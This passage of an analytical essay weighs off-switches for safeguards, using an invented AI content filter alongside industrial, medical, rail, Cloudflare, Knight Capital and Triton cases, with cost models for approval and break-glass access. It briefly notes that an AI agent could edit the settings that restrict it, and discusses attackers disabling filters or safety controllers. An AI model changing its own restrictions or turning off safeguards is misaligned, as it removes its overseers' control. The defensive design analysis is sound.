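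The crash is also a problem for the view that some safeguards need no switch. NHTSA's braking rule relies partly on the system detecting its own malfunction. MCAS responded to a broken sensor's readings as if the danger were real, and kept doing so. A designer who leaves out the switch has to be confident that the safeguard will detect its own errors, and MCAS did not make the obvious check of comparing the two sensors.

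### Between a full switch and none

We can use the broken filter from the invented AI service to compare the drawbacks of different designs. Suppose the repair takes three days. One faulty rule causes all the false trips and also accounts for 30 of the 90 harmful requests the filter catches each day. The company has a simpler backup filter that catches 50 harmful requests a day and blocks 1% of legitimate ones.

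| Arrangement | Extra harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No switch, so the faulty filter stays on | 0 | 29,970 |
| Whole filter off until the repair | 270 | 0 |
| Whole filter off, then forgotten until day 30 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Whole filter off, with automatic return after 8 hours and no renewal | 30 | 26,640 |
| Faulty rule off until the repair | 90 | 0 |
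| Simpler filter until the repair | 120 | 2,997 |

Having no switch is the best choice only if the harmful requests are very serious. A bypass that ends automatically can't be left on for a month by mistake, but the engineers would have to renew it eight times to cover the three days.

The component also has to come back on at a safe moment. Coming back on at the next start suits stability control, because the driver has usually left the snowdrift by then. It would be a bad idea for an airbag in front of an infant, and on Flight 302 restoring power brought back the fault the crew were trying to escape. A filter could run its old test cases before coming back on, and alert an engineer if it failed them.

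Turning off only the faulty rule restores as much legitimate traffic as turning off the whole filter, with a third of the extra harm. But somebody has to find the rule first, which can take hours, as it did at Cloudflare. A worried engineer may also choose the wrong switch from a panel of forty. One reasonable answer is to provide switches for individual rules and one for the whole filter, and require approval only for the latter.

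The simpler filter avoids that problem, because the engineers can switch to it before they know what has gone wrong. It blocks some honest users, but only a tenth as many as the broken one. Designers could remove the "off" position and let operators choose only between the two filters. Operators would still have a quick remedy, but neither they nor anyone who stole their passwords could run the system with no protection. Operators would also be less tempted to tamper with the protection, as workers often do when their machines have no suitable mode for the job.

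A backup has to work in the conditions that make it necessary. The 737's hand wheel was a simple mechanical backup, but the crew could not use it at the speed they had reached. A reserve filter could fail in a similar way if it read the same corrupted configuration file as the main one, or if it had never handled a full day's traffic.

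## How often safeguards are switched off improperly

Leaving the switch with operators makes sense only if they use it sparingly and turn the protection back on afterwards. Critics expect people to bypass a safety component whenever it annoys them and then forget to restore it. The evidence is mixed. European drivers in Volkswagen's data hardly ever turned off automatic braking, but some operators at Bayer habitually bypassed the interlock involved in the accident there. The drivers had little to gain from turning off the braking, whereas Bayer's operators were working around a weak heater, so people's reasons for using a switch may matter as much as who holds it.

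### Guards on German machines

German accident insurers have twice tried to estimate how often workers bypass (in specialist terms, "defeat") the safeguards on industrial machines. For example, a worker might tape down the switch that senses whether a guard is closed, so that the machine runs with the guard open.

German accident insurers had no direct count of the accidents caused by tampering with safeguards. They looked into tampering because over 400,000 accidents between 1998 and 2004 happened on machines that were apparently in proper working order, according to a press statement from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. Those made up 60% of all accidents on stationary industrial machines.

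The first study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), used two questionnaires, which three members of the team describe in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006). At training centres, 940 inspectors and safety engineers completed a two-page form. On average, they estimated that metalworking companies had bypassed 14% of their protective devices permanently and 23% temporarily, or 37% in all.

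Inspectors used the longer questionnaire when they found tampering at a company, and recorded 202 cases. These cases help explain why people bypass safeguards but can't show how often they do it, since every case involved a bypass. Workers often could not see the job properly with the guard in place, or found that it slowed them down. Some maintenance was impossible without a bypass. Operators also thought the extra danger was much smaller than the inspectors did.

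Most of the machines were recent and had the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so old equipment was not the main problem. In some cases, the supplier had explained how to tamper with the machine and provided the spanners.

The second study was a survey that DGUV's research institute ran between 2020 and 2022. DGUV published the results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024). The survey had 16 questions and took less than five minutes. The institute recruited people at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media advertisements. Almost 70% of the 839 participants were safety professionals.

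| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the estimates | 940 inspectors and safety experts at training centres | 839 volunteers, mostly safety professionals |
| Industries | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Temporary bypass | 23% | 17.2% |
| Permanent bypass | 14% | 10% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The apparent fall between the two totals is hard to interpret because the older one counts protective devices and the newer one counts machines, which can have several devices each. If every machine had three, and workers bypassed each one independently 10% of the time, about 27% of machines would have at least one bypassed device. The newer total of 27.2% of machines could therefore mean a much smaller share of devices, which would make the fall larger. However, the closest match to the metalworking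 companies of 2006 is the newer survey's figure for wood and metal firms, which is 39.6% of machines and shows no fall.

Most respondents (57.3%) thought bypassing had become less common over the past ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common. The majority may be right, but many of them were judging the results of their own profession's work.

Neither study counted bypasses on a representative sample of machines. People who answer a survey about tampering may have seen more of it than most, which would make the estimates too high. Workers may also hide bypasses when a safety adviser visits, which would make the estimates too low. The answers varied widely, so the averages give only a rough idea of the scale.

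The two studies agree more closely on whether people restore the protection. In both, a little over a third of bypasses are permanent (14 out of 37, and 10 out of 27.2). If the experts are roughly right, people who bypass a safeguard often restore it later.

Those permanent bypasses probably account for most of the time that machines run unprotected. If each temporary bypass covers 2% of a machine's running time, temporary bypasses would leave only about 0.3% of all machine time unprotected, while permanent ones would leave 10%. A rule that made every bypass expire would remove most of that exposure, even if it didn't stop anyone from starting a new one. But a timer can't undo a bypass made with tape, so the rule would help only if workers used an official switch.

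### When a superior knows

In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass, and only 16.9% could say definitely that no superior had known. Respondents from companies where superiors tolerated bypassing, at least in some circumstances, estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report that it had caused an accident (36.8% compared with 17.9%).

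DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on how often workers bypass safeguards. That is plausible, but more bypassing could also lead more superiors to know about it, even if managers had no influence on how often it happens. If a superior has a 5% chance of noticing each bypassed machine, the chance that they know of at least one is about 23% in a factory with five such machines and about 64% in a factory with 20.

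Company size may also explain part of the difference. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees reported more tolerance of bypassing by managers than those from large companies, and more bypassing (37.1% of machines against 23.1%). Small firms may have less money for machines that are easy to use with the guards on. DGUV's analysis by size appears to contain a mistake, because it attributes every answer that bypassing is acceptable or tolerable to small firms. Those answers made up 18.6% of the total, but only 14% of respondents worked in or for a small firm.

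Whatever the cause, the figures are a problem for any scheme that relies on a supervisor's signature, such as the formal permits at the Port Arthur refinery, because supervisors in many factories apparently knew about a bypass and let it continue. This supports choosing an approver from outside production. But most of the respondents were safety professionals, and they still reported bypasses on more than a quarter of machines, so employing such people achieves little if workers never ask them before bypassing a safeguard.

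Employees of the manufacturers who supply the safeguards sometimes bypass them too. About one respondent in five (21.3%) had seen this happen, most often during the installation or testing of a machine. Workers who watch an expert do this may well conclude that it is safe.

### Taking away the reason

When asked which tasks most often led to a bypass, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% named setting up or adjusting a machine, and 51.1% named repairs. All three tasks may require workers to watch the moving parts closely. If opening the guard stops the machine and the manufacturer has provided no safe way to run it with the guard open, a bypass may be the only way to do the job.

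The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024) tells designers of interlocks to expect people to defeat them. It defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action" that a person can carry out by hand or with readily available objects, such as screws, coins, tape and spare keys. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a taped-down switch purely as the worker's misconduct.

The standard has a chapter on reducing the motivation to defeat an interlock and also covers ways to make defeating one harder. One way is to code the part on the guard that operates the switch, so that a spare from the storeroom won't work. A high-level code has more than 1,000 variations. An article about an earlier edition in the safety magazine SHP also mentions putting the interlock out of reach and testing it regularly for signs of tampering.

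Obstacles to bypassing a safeguard do not help a worker who still has to see inside the machine. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a checklist of 72 incentives to bypass, which safety staff tested at four companies. The incentives include false alarms, poor visibility, managers who tolerate bypassing, and the lack of a suitable operating mode. At one company, staff rated the probability that someone would bypass the gate on a small bag press as high during troubleshooting but moderate during normal operation.

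The remedy is a safe mode for the task. With the guard open, the machine might run at a quarter of its normal speed, and only while the worker holds down a button, so the worker can see the fault and stop the machine by letting go. The simpler reserve filter in the invented AI service has the same purpose.

Asked what would help prevent bypassing, 72.4% of respondents to the German survey chose "intelligent safeguards", such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine, while 48.8% chose tougher action by management. Neither study tested whether machines with a safe mode have fewer bypasses, so the case for safe modes rests mainly on workers' reasons for tampering.

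### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors override most of the warnings that hospital computers give them when two drugs may interact dangerously. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), combined 16 articles and estimated a rate of 90%.

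An override is milder than a bypass, because the computer will still check the next prescription. An override may also be the right decision. Suppose that 85 of every 100 alerts are unnecessary. A doctor who overrides 80 of the 100 may have made no mistakes, or may have ignored all 15 that mattered, so the override rate alone doesn't show how many overrides were improper.

Somebody has to review override decisions to tell which were inappropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that researchers who did so found rates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to over 90%. The reasons doctors entered, such as "Will monitor", explained little of their behaviour. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

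*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found that whether overrides were appropriate depended largely on the type of alert. It also found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with decision support reduce medication errors. A safeguard can therefore be useful even if people override it most of the time. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the real ones.

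Making an alert harder to override seems to greatly reduce how often doctors override it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that used three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning, and about 1% of those that triggered a reminder. However, the levels covered different kinds of problem, and doctors may have been more willing to correct the ones with mandatory alerts anyway.

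The override on hospital medicine cabinets is a closer parallel to a safety toggle. These cabinets release drugs electronically, and the override lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of the research, reports that many studies found unnecessarily frequent use of the override, including when the need was not urgent. Suggested causes include queues at the cabinet, confusion about when an override is allowed and too little training. As with the German machines, a hospital could remove some of these causes while still letting nurses use the override in an emergency.

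### A steam train at Wootton Bassett, 7 March 2015

Hospital computers record each override, and factory safety advisers can inspect the machines in person, but a bypass on a moving train may go unnoticed unless someone reads the train's recorder. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), from the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a practice of bypassing that was discovered only because a train ran past a red signal.

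The train was a charter service from Bristol to Southend, pulled by a 1940s steam locomotive called Tangmere. The locomotive had two modern safety systems. The Automatic Warning System sounds a horn when the train approaches a caution signal, a red signal or certain speed restrictions. It applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button within about 2.7 seconds. The Train Protection and Warning System applies the brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

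Opening a valve near the cab floor of the locomotive Tangmere stopped the warning system from applying the brakes. Crews needed the valve when the system was faulty or another locomotive was towing Tangmere. Opening it also stopped the protection system from applying the brakes, though both systems otherwise seemed to work normally.

Near Wootton Bassett, the driver of a steam train was leaning out of the window because steam and smoke blocked the view ahead. A warning sounded for a speed restriction, and the brakes came on because the driver took 4.1 seconds to respond. The rules required the driver to stop and call the signaller, but a steam train takes a long time to get going again, and stopping would probably have delayed other trains. The driver indicated to the fireman what had happened, and the fireman opened the valve.

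The brakes released just before the train passed a caution signal, which the driver missed. About a minute later, the protection system detected that the train was approaching a red signal at 53 mph, above the 45 mph limit, and tried to apply the brakes, but this had no effect. The driver then saw the signal and braked, but the train stopped 550 metres beyond it, across the junction. Another passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal. Nobody was hurt. RAIB calculated that with a working protection system the train would still have passed the signal, but could not have hit the other train.

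The driver knew the rule about stopping and had attended the company's annual safety briefing two days earlier. But neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that the valve disabled both systems. They thought they were overriding one unwanted brake application, but they had disabled the protection they needed a minute later.

RAIB could not establish how often crews used the valve to override the brakes. Some witnesses said it happened on virtually every journey, and others said two or three times in several years. Since people who knew the same locomotive disagreed so much, a safety adviser's estimate for a whole company also deserves some caution. The operator, West Coast Railways, had recorder data for only three earlier days on the main line, and on two of them crews had overridden the brakes while carrying passengers. Three days may not be typical, but from these data and the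 witnesses' accounts, RAIB concluded that the bypass had almost certainly become accepted practice among some of Tangmere's crews.

The company had let several controls lapse. A reviewer had approved the valve's position years earlier on the grounds that an inspector normally rode on steam locomotives and a wire seal protected the valve. By 2015 the company no longer sent an inspector on every trip, and most crew members who knew the locomotive said they had never seen a seal on the valve. The recorder's channel for the valve had not worked for at least ten months. Investigators could still identify bypasses from the other channels, but the company didn't routinely look at the data.

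Witnesses told RAIB that crews were unlikely to have misused the valve with an inspector in the cab. This is only the witnesses' opinion, but it supports having somebody independent present. Having an inspector on the train also avoids the delay of asking for approval, because the inspector would have seen everything as it happened.

Drivers also could not always hear the warning horn, and missed warnings led to unwanted brake applications, which gave them a recurring reason to open the valve. The horn's specified volume was 90 to 95 decibels, and RAIB measured up to 91 decibels of background noise in a similar cab. Industry guidance recommends that alarms be at least 15 to 25 decibels louder than their surroundings. Crews had complained, and in 2013 the maintenance company moved the horn closer to the driver, but drivers still missed warnings.

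It would not have solved the whole problem. In October 2015, seven months after the incident, a fireman from the same company bypassed the protection system's brakes on another steam locomotive near Doncaster to save time.

### What AI companies could count

Better data should be easier to collect for AI guardrails, because software can record every change to a setting. A useful record would show who requested each bypass, who approved it and why, how much it disabled, when it was due to end and when it ended.

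Counting bypasses would not be enough, because their length also matters. Suppose two companies each turn off a filter 12 times a year. The first always restores it after four hours, so its service runs unfiltered for 48 hours, or 0.5% of the year. The second does the same 11 times but once forgets to restore the filter for 30 days, for a total of 764 hours, or 8.7%. Somebody would also have to review a sample of the bypasses to see whether the filter was at fault, as researchers did with the drug alerts.

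Measuring the harm is harder, but some systems already allow it. Microsoft's "annotate only" setting, for example, labels content without blocking it, so a company could count the flagged content that got through during a bypass. If the filter was faulty, people would need to check some of the labels by hand.

Comparing the possible holders of the switch would take an experiment. A provider could let some customers turn off a low-risk filter themselves and require others, chosen at random, to get a second person's approval. It could then compare how long the bypasses lasted, how many were justified and how much legitimate work was lost while waiting for approval. If customers chose their own group, the more careful ones might choose to have an approver, and the comparison would have the same weakness as the German figures on tolerant managers.

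It is unclear whether any AI provider publishes figures like these. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 sessions that never switched to a weaker model measures how often a safeguard acted, and the number of firms with access to Mythos measures how many had permission to work with fewer restrictions. Neither figure shows how often people turn off a safeguard or whether they turn it back on. Quarterly totals would reveal little as long as they didn't identify customers whose filters were off, though providers might worry that publishing more would help attackers.

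## How the switch itself fails or is attacked

A safety toggle is one more piece of equipment or software, so it can break, and an intruder can look for it. Engineers disagree about whether adding one removes more risk than it creates.

Lorin Hochstein concedes in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that kill switches, like other protections, bring new ways to fail. Hochstein thinks protective subsystems cause much of the trouble in very reliable systems, but is still "a huge fan of killswitches". Hochstein argues that every system eventually behaves unexpectedly, and that engineers cope better if they have plenty of controls to adjust while it runs.

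Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues nearly the opposite in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. A fallback is a second way of getting a result when the first fails, and Amazon almost never builds one. Because a fallback rarely runs, its faults can stay hidden for years and then appear during an outage, when the people who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works.

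Gabrielson's example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The shopping site showed a delivery time for each product, and each web server kept a local copy of these times because the main database could not handle so many requests. If the local copy failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the local copies failed at about the same time. The servers then overwhelmed the database, which took down the whole site and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without this fallback to the database, the site would only have stopped showing delivery times.

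The simpler reserve filter in the invented AI service is a fallback too, so it needs enough capacity for the full traffic. Turning a filter off completely leaves the servers with less work, but it can still cause a failure if other parts of the program rely on the filter's results. A dependence of this kind caused Cloudflare's second outage in late 2025.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's firewall checks the contents of web requests for attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were increasing the amount the firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. During the gradual release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They turned the tool off because they didn't need it at the time and it had no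 effect on customers' traffic.

The tool worked through the firewall's own rules. Each rule selects requests and applies an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and Cloudflare used it to test new rules before release. The engineers used a kill switch, intended for malfunctioning rules, to disable the test rules. They followed the written procedure and had used the switch in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule.

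In simplified form, the program worked like this:

```
if not switched_off(rule):
    result.execute = run_test_rules()

if rule.action == "execute":
    save(result.execute.findings)
```

The kill switch worked correctly in the first step, so the servers skipped the test rules and never created the object that normally held the findings. The second step tried to use the missing object, and the program returned an error instead of the customer's web page.

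The engineers made the change at 08:47 UTC through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The change had reached the whole network by 08:48, and automatic alerts went off at 08:50. The engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who used both Cloudflare's older traffic software and its standard set of firewall rules. Those customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

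The error had been in the older software for years. Cloudflare's newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, did not fail.

The engineers were only turning off a testing tool that day, but the kill switch can also disable the rules that protect customers, which makes it a safety toggle. If they had first used it on an "execute" rule while a faulty rule was blocking legitimate visitors, they would have turned a partial failure into a complete one.

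### Testing the off position

A simple test could have revealed the error. An engineer could have applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule on a test server with the older software and the standard rules, sent one ordinary web request, and checked that the visitor received the page. Checking only that the server skipped the rule would have missed the error.

Cloudflare names four kinds of action and has two versions of its traffic software, so eight tests would cover the kill switch on every combination. Testing gets harder if several switches can be off at once. Forty switches can be set in over a trillion ways. Testing each switch alone and then every pair takes 40 + 780, or 820 tests. A computer could run that many, but they would miss a fault that appears only when three particular switches are off together.

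If a fallback is essential, AWS recommends using it as often as possible in normal operation. The AI company could send 1% of its requests through the reserve filter every day, including about one harmful request. Because the reserve filter catches a smaller share of harmful requests than the main filter, this would let through about 0.4 extra harmful requests a day. It would also block about 10 legitimate ones. Finding faults early seems to justify these errors, unless the harmful requests are very serious.

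Sending 1% of requests through the filter would not show whether it had the capacity to handle all of them. Amazon's fallback failed because it lacked that capacity. The company running the filter would also need to test it at full load, perhaps by replaying old requests on a copy of the service. It could test the off position the same way, without exposing anyone to an unfiltered model.

### Staging the change

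Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and its systems reversed the release automatically if they detected a problem. Settings skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond to attackers within seconds. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that applies the same gradual release to settings, including control flags like the one involved in December.

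Staging would have had almost no downside on 5 December, because nobody urgently needed the testing tool to be off. In an emergency, though, it delays the remedy. Suppose the invented AI service's engineers turn off their broken filter for 1% of traffic, wait five minutes, extend this to 10%, wait another five minutes and then turn it off for everyone. The table compares this with turning it off everywhere at once. In the faulty case, the switch makes every request it affects fail, and engineers need 25 minutes to undo a change made everywhere. If they stage the change, an automatic check catches the problem after the first five minutes.

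| Legitimate requests lost in the first 25 minutes | Switch works | Switch is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off everywhere at once | 0 | 1,734 |
| Off in stages | 66 | 177 |

On these figures, staging is better if the switch has more than about a 4% chance of being faulty. A team that tests its switch every week could reasonably turn the filter off everywhere at once, but a team using it for the first time should go in stages. The invented service is rather small for staging, since only three or four requests would pass through the first stage in five minutes. That is enough to notice that everything is failing, but not a subtler fault. The table also leaves out the harmful requests that get through while the filter is off.

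### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million after it reused an old feature flag. The flag selected a way of trading and didn't disable any protection, but many software safety toggles are also feature flags and can fail in the same way.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the loss. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the program, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, which meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order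 was filled. Knight didn't test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

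The scheme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

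While trying to stop the trades, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse, because the earlier version still contained Power Peg, and further orders started it on those servers too.

Installing the code in stages didn't help either. The new and old code both did nothing until orders arrived with the flag set, so all the servers looked healthy. Google's staged rollout of its quota check in 2025 had the same weakness. A staged release therefore has to include the moment the setting takes effect. Knight could have sent a test order to each server with the flag set and checked the output.

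The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counting function. Neither would have taken much work. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 and giving the new function a new flag would have been safer still.

*August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), an update to the popular programming tool Visual Studio Code, changed an existing setting that automatically approves an AI agent's actions. Some users had turned it on without thinking much about the consequences. The update gave the setting a clearer name and did not carry over anyone's earlier choice, so users who still wanted it had to turn it on again. This inconvenienced people who had chosen it deliberately, but it removed permissions that others had granted by mistake.

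A mismatch like Knight's would be less obvious in an AI filter. If one of the invented service's eight servers misread a flag and stopped filtering, about 11 extra harmful requests a day would get through. The number caught would fall from 90 to about 79, which staff might attribute to a quiet day. To detect the problem, they would need each server to report whether its filter was running, because the central administration page would show only the intended setting.

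### The key in the Triton attack

Physical switches depend on people leaving them in the right position. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders tampered with a Schneider Electric Triconex safety controller at an industrial plant. The controller has a key switch that engineers turn to "program" when they need to change its instructions.

According to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, somebody had left the controller's key in the "program" position while the plant was running, and the controller cabinets were unlocked. The malware worked only with the key in that position, according to a US advisory reprinted in AUSCERT's *ESB 2018.1187* (2018). The controller detected an anomaly on 4 August and shut the plant down safely.

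When the key is turned to "program", the controller continues to protect the plant, but someone who has reached the controller over a network can change or remove that protection. Operators may see no difference in how the plant runs, so the key can stay in the wrong position for a long time.

An attacker can also make a bypass much more dangerous than random failures would. If technicians bypass the automatic shut-off on Goteti's pressure vessel for one hour, an explosion requires the ordinary controller to fail in that hour and the relief valve to fail as well. The chance of that is about 0.1/8,760 × 0.01, or 1 in 9 million. An intruder who can disable the shut-off and also raise the pressure doesn't need the controller to fail. Only the relief valve would then protect the vessel, so the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 100.

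US officials worried about this kind of combined attack. In a passage quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017), they said the Triton malware did nothing catastrophic by itself but could be very damaging if combined with malware that interfered with the industrial process.

The Canadian centre passed on Schneider Electric's advice to keep controllers in locked cabinets and never leave them in "program" mode. The company also advised plants to remove the key and store it securely, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in "program". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later repeated the advice about alarms in *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module*.

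The advice is still needed. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning issued jointly with six other US agencies, describes attacks on controllers in water, energy and local government. The intruders changed the controllers' programs and disabled important shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to the operators.

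The agencies recommend keeping a controller's physical switch in "run" and moving it only for an update. In July they added that engineers should check the program before turning the switch back. Otherwise the switch, which is meant to prevent tampering, may protect an intruder's changes from correction.

### Requiring someone to be there

One advantage of a physical switch over a password is that an intruder in another country can't turn it. But Dragos, an industrial security company, warns in *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020) that even with the key switch set to "run", attackers could exploit defects in the Triconex communication module to interrupt the safety system's service or prepare a later attack. A system with a key switch therefore still needs a separate, well-protected network.

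Physical presence also takes time. An engineer in a refinery can walk to the cabinet, but a small water company may have a pumping station two hours' drive away, and its engineer will be tempted to leave the switch in a position that allows remote changes. Some controllers have only a software version of the switch. For these, the FBI and its partners recommend protection that limits who can change the program remotely. A software switch is more convenient, but an intruder might steal the password.

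Companies that run AI services often rent servers in someone else's building, so they can't put the filter's switch in a locked cabinet. They could require an engineer to touch a small security device connected to their laptop before the filter turns off. Neither a stolen password nor a program running on the server would then be enough to turn it off. An attacker could still succeed by tricking an engineer into approving the change.

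### Alarms that people notice

An alarm can limit the damage when somebody leaves a switch in the wrong position, but only if it reaches a person who will act on it. On 1 August 2012, an internal system at Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30. The emails mentioned an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

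People who receive too many alarms tend to ignore them, as doctors do with drug warnings. If a plant's key stays in "program" for months, operators will stop noticing the alarm on their screens. Managers need to treat the alarm as a fault to correct that day. For an AI filter, the alarm could go immediately to the engineers on duty, and to someone outside their team if the filter is still off after the approved time. Staff should also test the alarm, since it can break without anyone noticing, as the recorder channel for Tangmere's bypass valve did.

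### Keeping the switch outside what it protects

Operators need to be able to reach a switch when the system around it has failed. Cloudflare says its security systems delayed the repair in December, as they had in November. This delay may explain part of the 21 minutes between the first alerts and the reversal, because the engineers had identified the problem soon after making the change.

Cloudflare's new backup routes for staff should help, but each is another possible way in for an attacker. A company has to guard its backup route as carefully as the normal one without making it depend on the same equipment. In the AI service, engineers should not have to log in through a page that stops working when the filter does.

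The system that a safeguard restrains must also be unable to operate the switch. Visual Studio Code now makes its AI agent ask the user before editing configuration files, because an agent could otherwise change the settings that restrict it. The invented service could apply the same principle by letting its servers read the filter's setting but allowing only a separate system, with its own passwords, to change it. An attacker who tricked the model or took over a server would still have to break into that separate system to turn the filter off everywhere.

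### Whether a switch is worth the risk

A rough comparison of the two Cloudflare outages suggests that an instant switch for the bot detector could have prevented more disruption in November than a faulty switch caused in December. The December failure affected 28% of traffic for 25 minutes, which is equivalent to losing all traffic for 7 minutes. The instant switch could have shortened the November outage by 53 minutes, which would outweigh the December failure if the November outage affected more than about 13% of traffic (7/53). It affected much more than that.

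This is some evidence for Hochstein's view, but two outages are too few to show how often a switch helps or fails. Cloudflare had also used its kill switch successfully before December, but doesn't say how many times or how much disruption that prevented. Hochstein warns against reading much into two outages so close together, since even random events tend to cluster. If 12 plane crashes happened at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 1 in 19,000.

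The comparison also counts only lost traffic, not any attacks that some websites might have suffered while the bot detector was off. An intruder who gained control of the switch could have chosen when to turn the detector off. The benefit of a quick remedy probably outweighs this risk for an AI filter that blocks insults. A switch that works over the internet is much harder to justify for a safety controller at a chemical plant, because an intruder could use it to help cause an explosion and the engineers could use a key instead.

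Gabrielson's argument is strongest for teams that can't test a switch regularly. AWS has found that making the main system more reliable usually helps more than adding a fallback that seldom runs. A small company with a reasonably good AI filter might therefore do better to fix the filter's false trips and keep a tested earlier version ready than to add an off switch that nobody will test until the filter breaks.

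## Whether emergency access with later review resolves the conflict

Operators want to switch off a faulty safeguard at once, and process-safety engineers want someone else to agree first. Much of their disagreement is about whether waiting for approval causes more harm than it prevents. Emergency access is a compromise that lets the operator override the restriction immediately, but the system records the override and someone reviews the decision afterwards. It is also called break-glass access, after fire alarms that anyone can set off by breaking a pane of glass. How well it works depends largely on how soon the review happens and how much harm can occur before then.

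### When approval is worth the wait

A simple model with invented numbers can make the dispute more precise. Suppose an operator who asks to disable a safeguard is right to do so with probability p. A fault in the safeguard causes a loss of F an hour until the operator disables it. If the operator is wrong, running without the safeguard causes a loss of H an hour for T hours. Approval takes d hours, and the approver stops a share q of the wrong requests.

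Approval delays every justified bypass, which costs p × F × d per request on average. It prevents harm worth (1 − p) × q × H × T. Approval therefore pays when

(1 − p) × q × H × T > p × F × d.

Suppose p is 0.9, F is $10,000 an hour, d is half an hour, q is 0.8 and T is six hours. Waiting for approval then costs 0.9 × 10,000 × 0.5 = $4,500 per request. Approval prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.48 hours of unjustified running without protection. Requiring approval is worthwhile if H is more than 4,500/0.48 = $9,375 an hour, slightly less than the hourly cost of the fault.

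The answer depends heavily on p, how often operators are right. H has to exceed $1,042 an hour if they are right half the time, and $103,125 if they are right 99% of the time. People who disagree about approval may be imagining different operators, and the evidence does little to settle which view of them is accurate. For example, researchers who reviewed doctors' overrides of drug alerts reached very different figures for how many were inappropriate.

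The model also leaves out mistaken refusals. If an approver refused 2% of justified requests and each refusal left the fault in place for another six hours, approval would cost $1,080 more, and H would then have to exceed $11,625.

### Acting first and reviewing later

Suppose the operator acts immediately and someone reviews the bypass an hour later. Assume for now that the reviewer ends every wrong bypass and leaves every justified one in place. Wrong bypasses then last one hour instead of six, and justified ones start without delay. The table gives the average cost per request.

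| Arrangement | H = $5,000 | H = $20,000 | H = $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator acts alone, no review | $3,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Approval first, no review | $5,100 | $6,900 | $16,500 |
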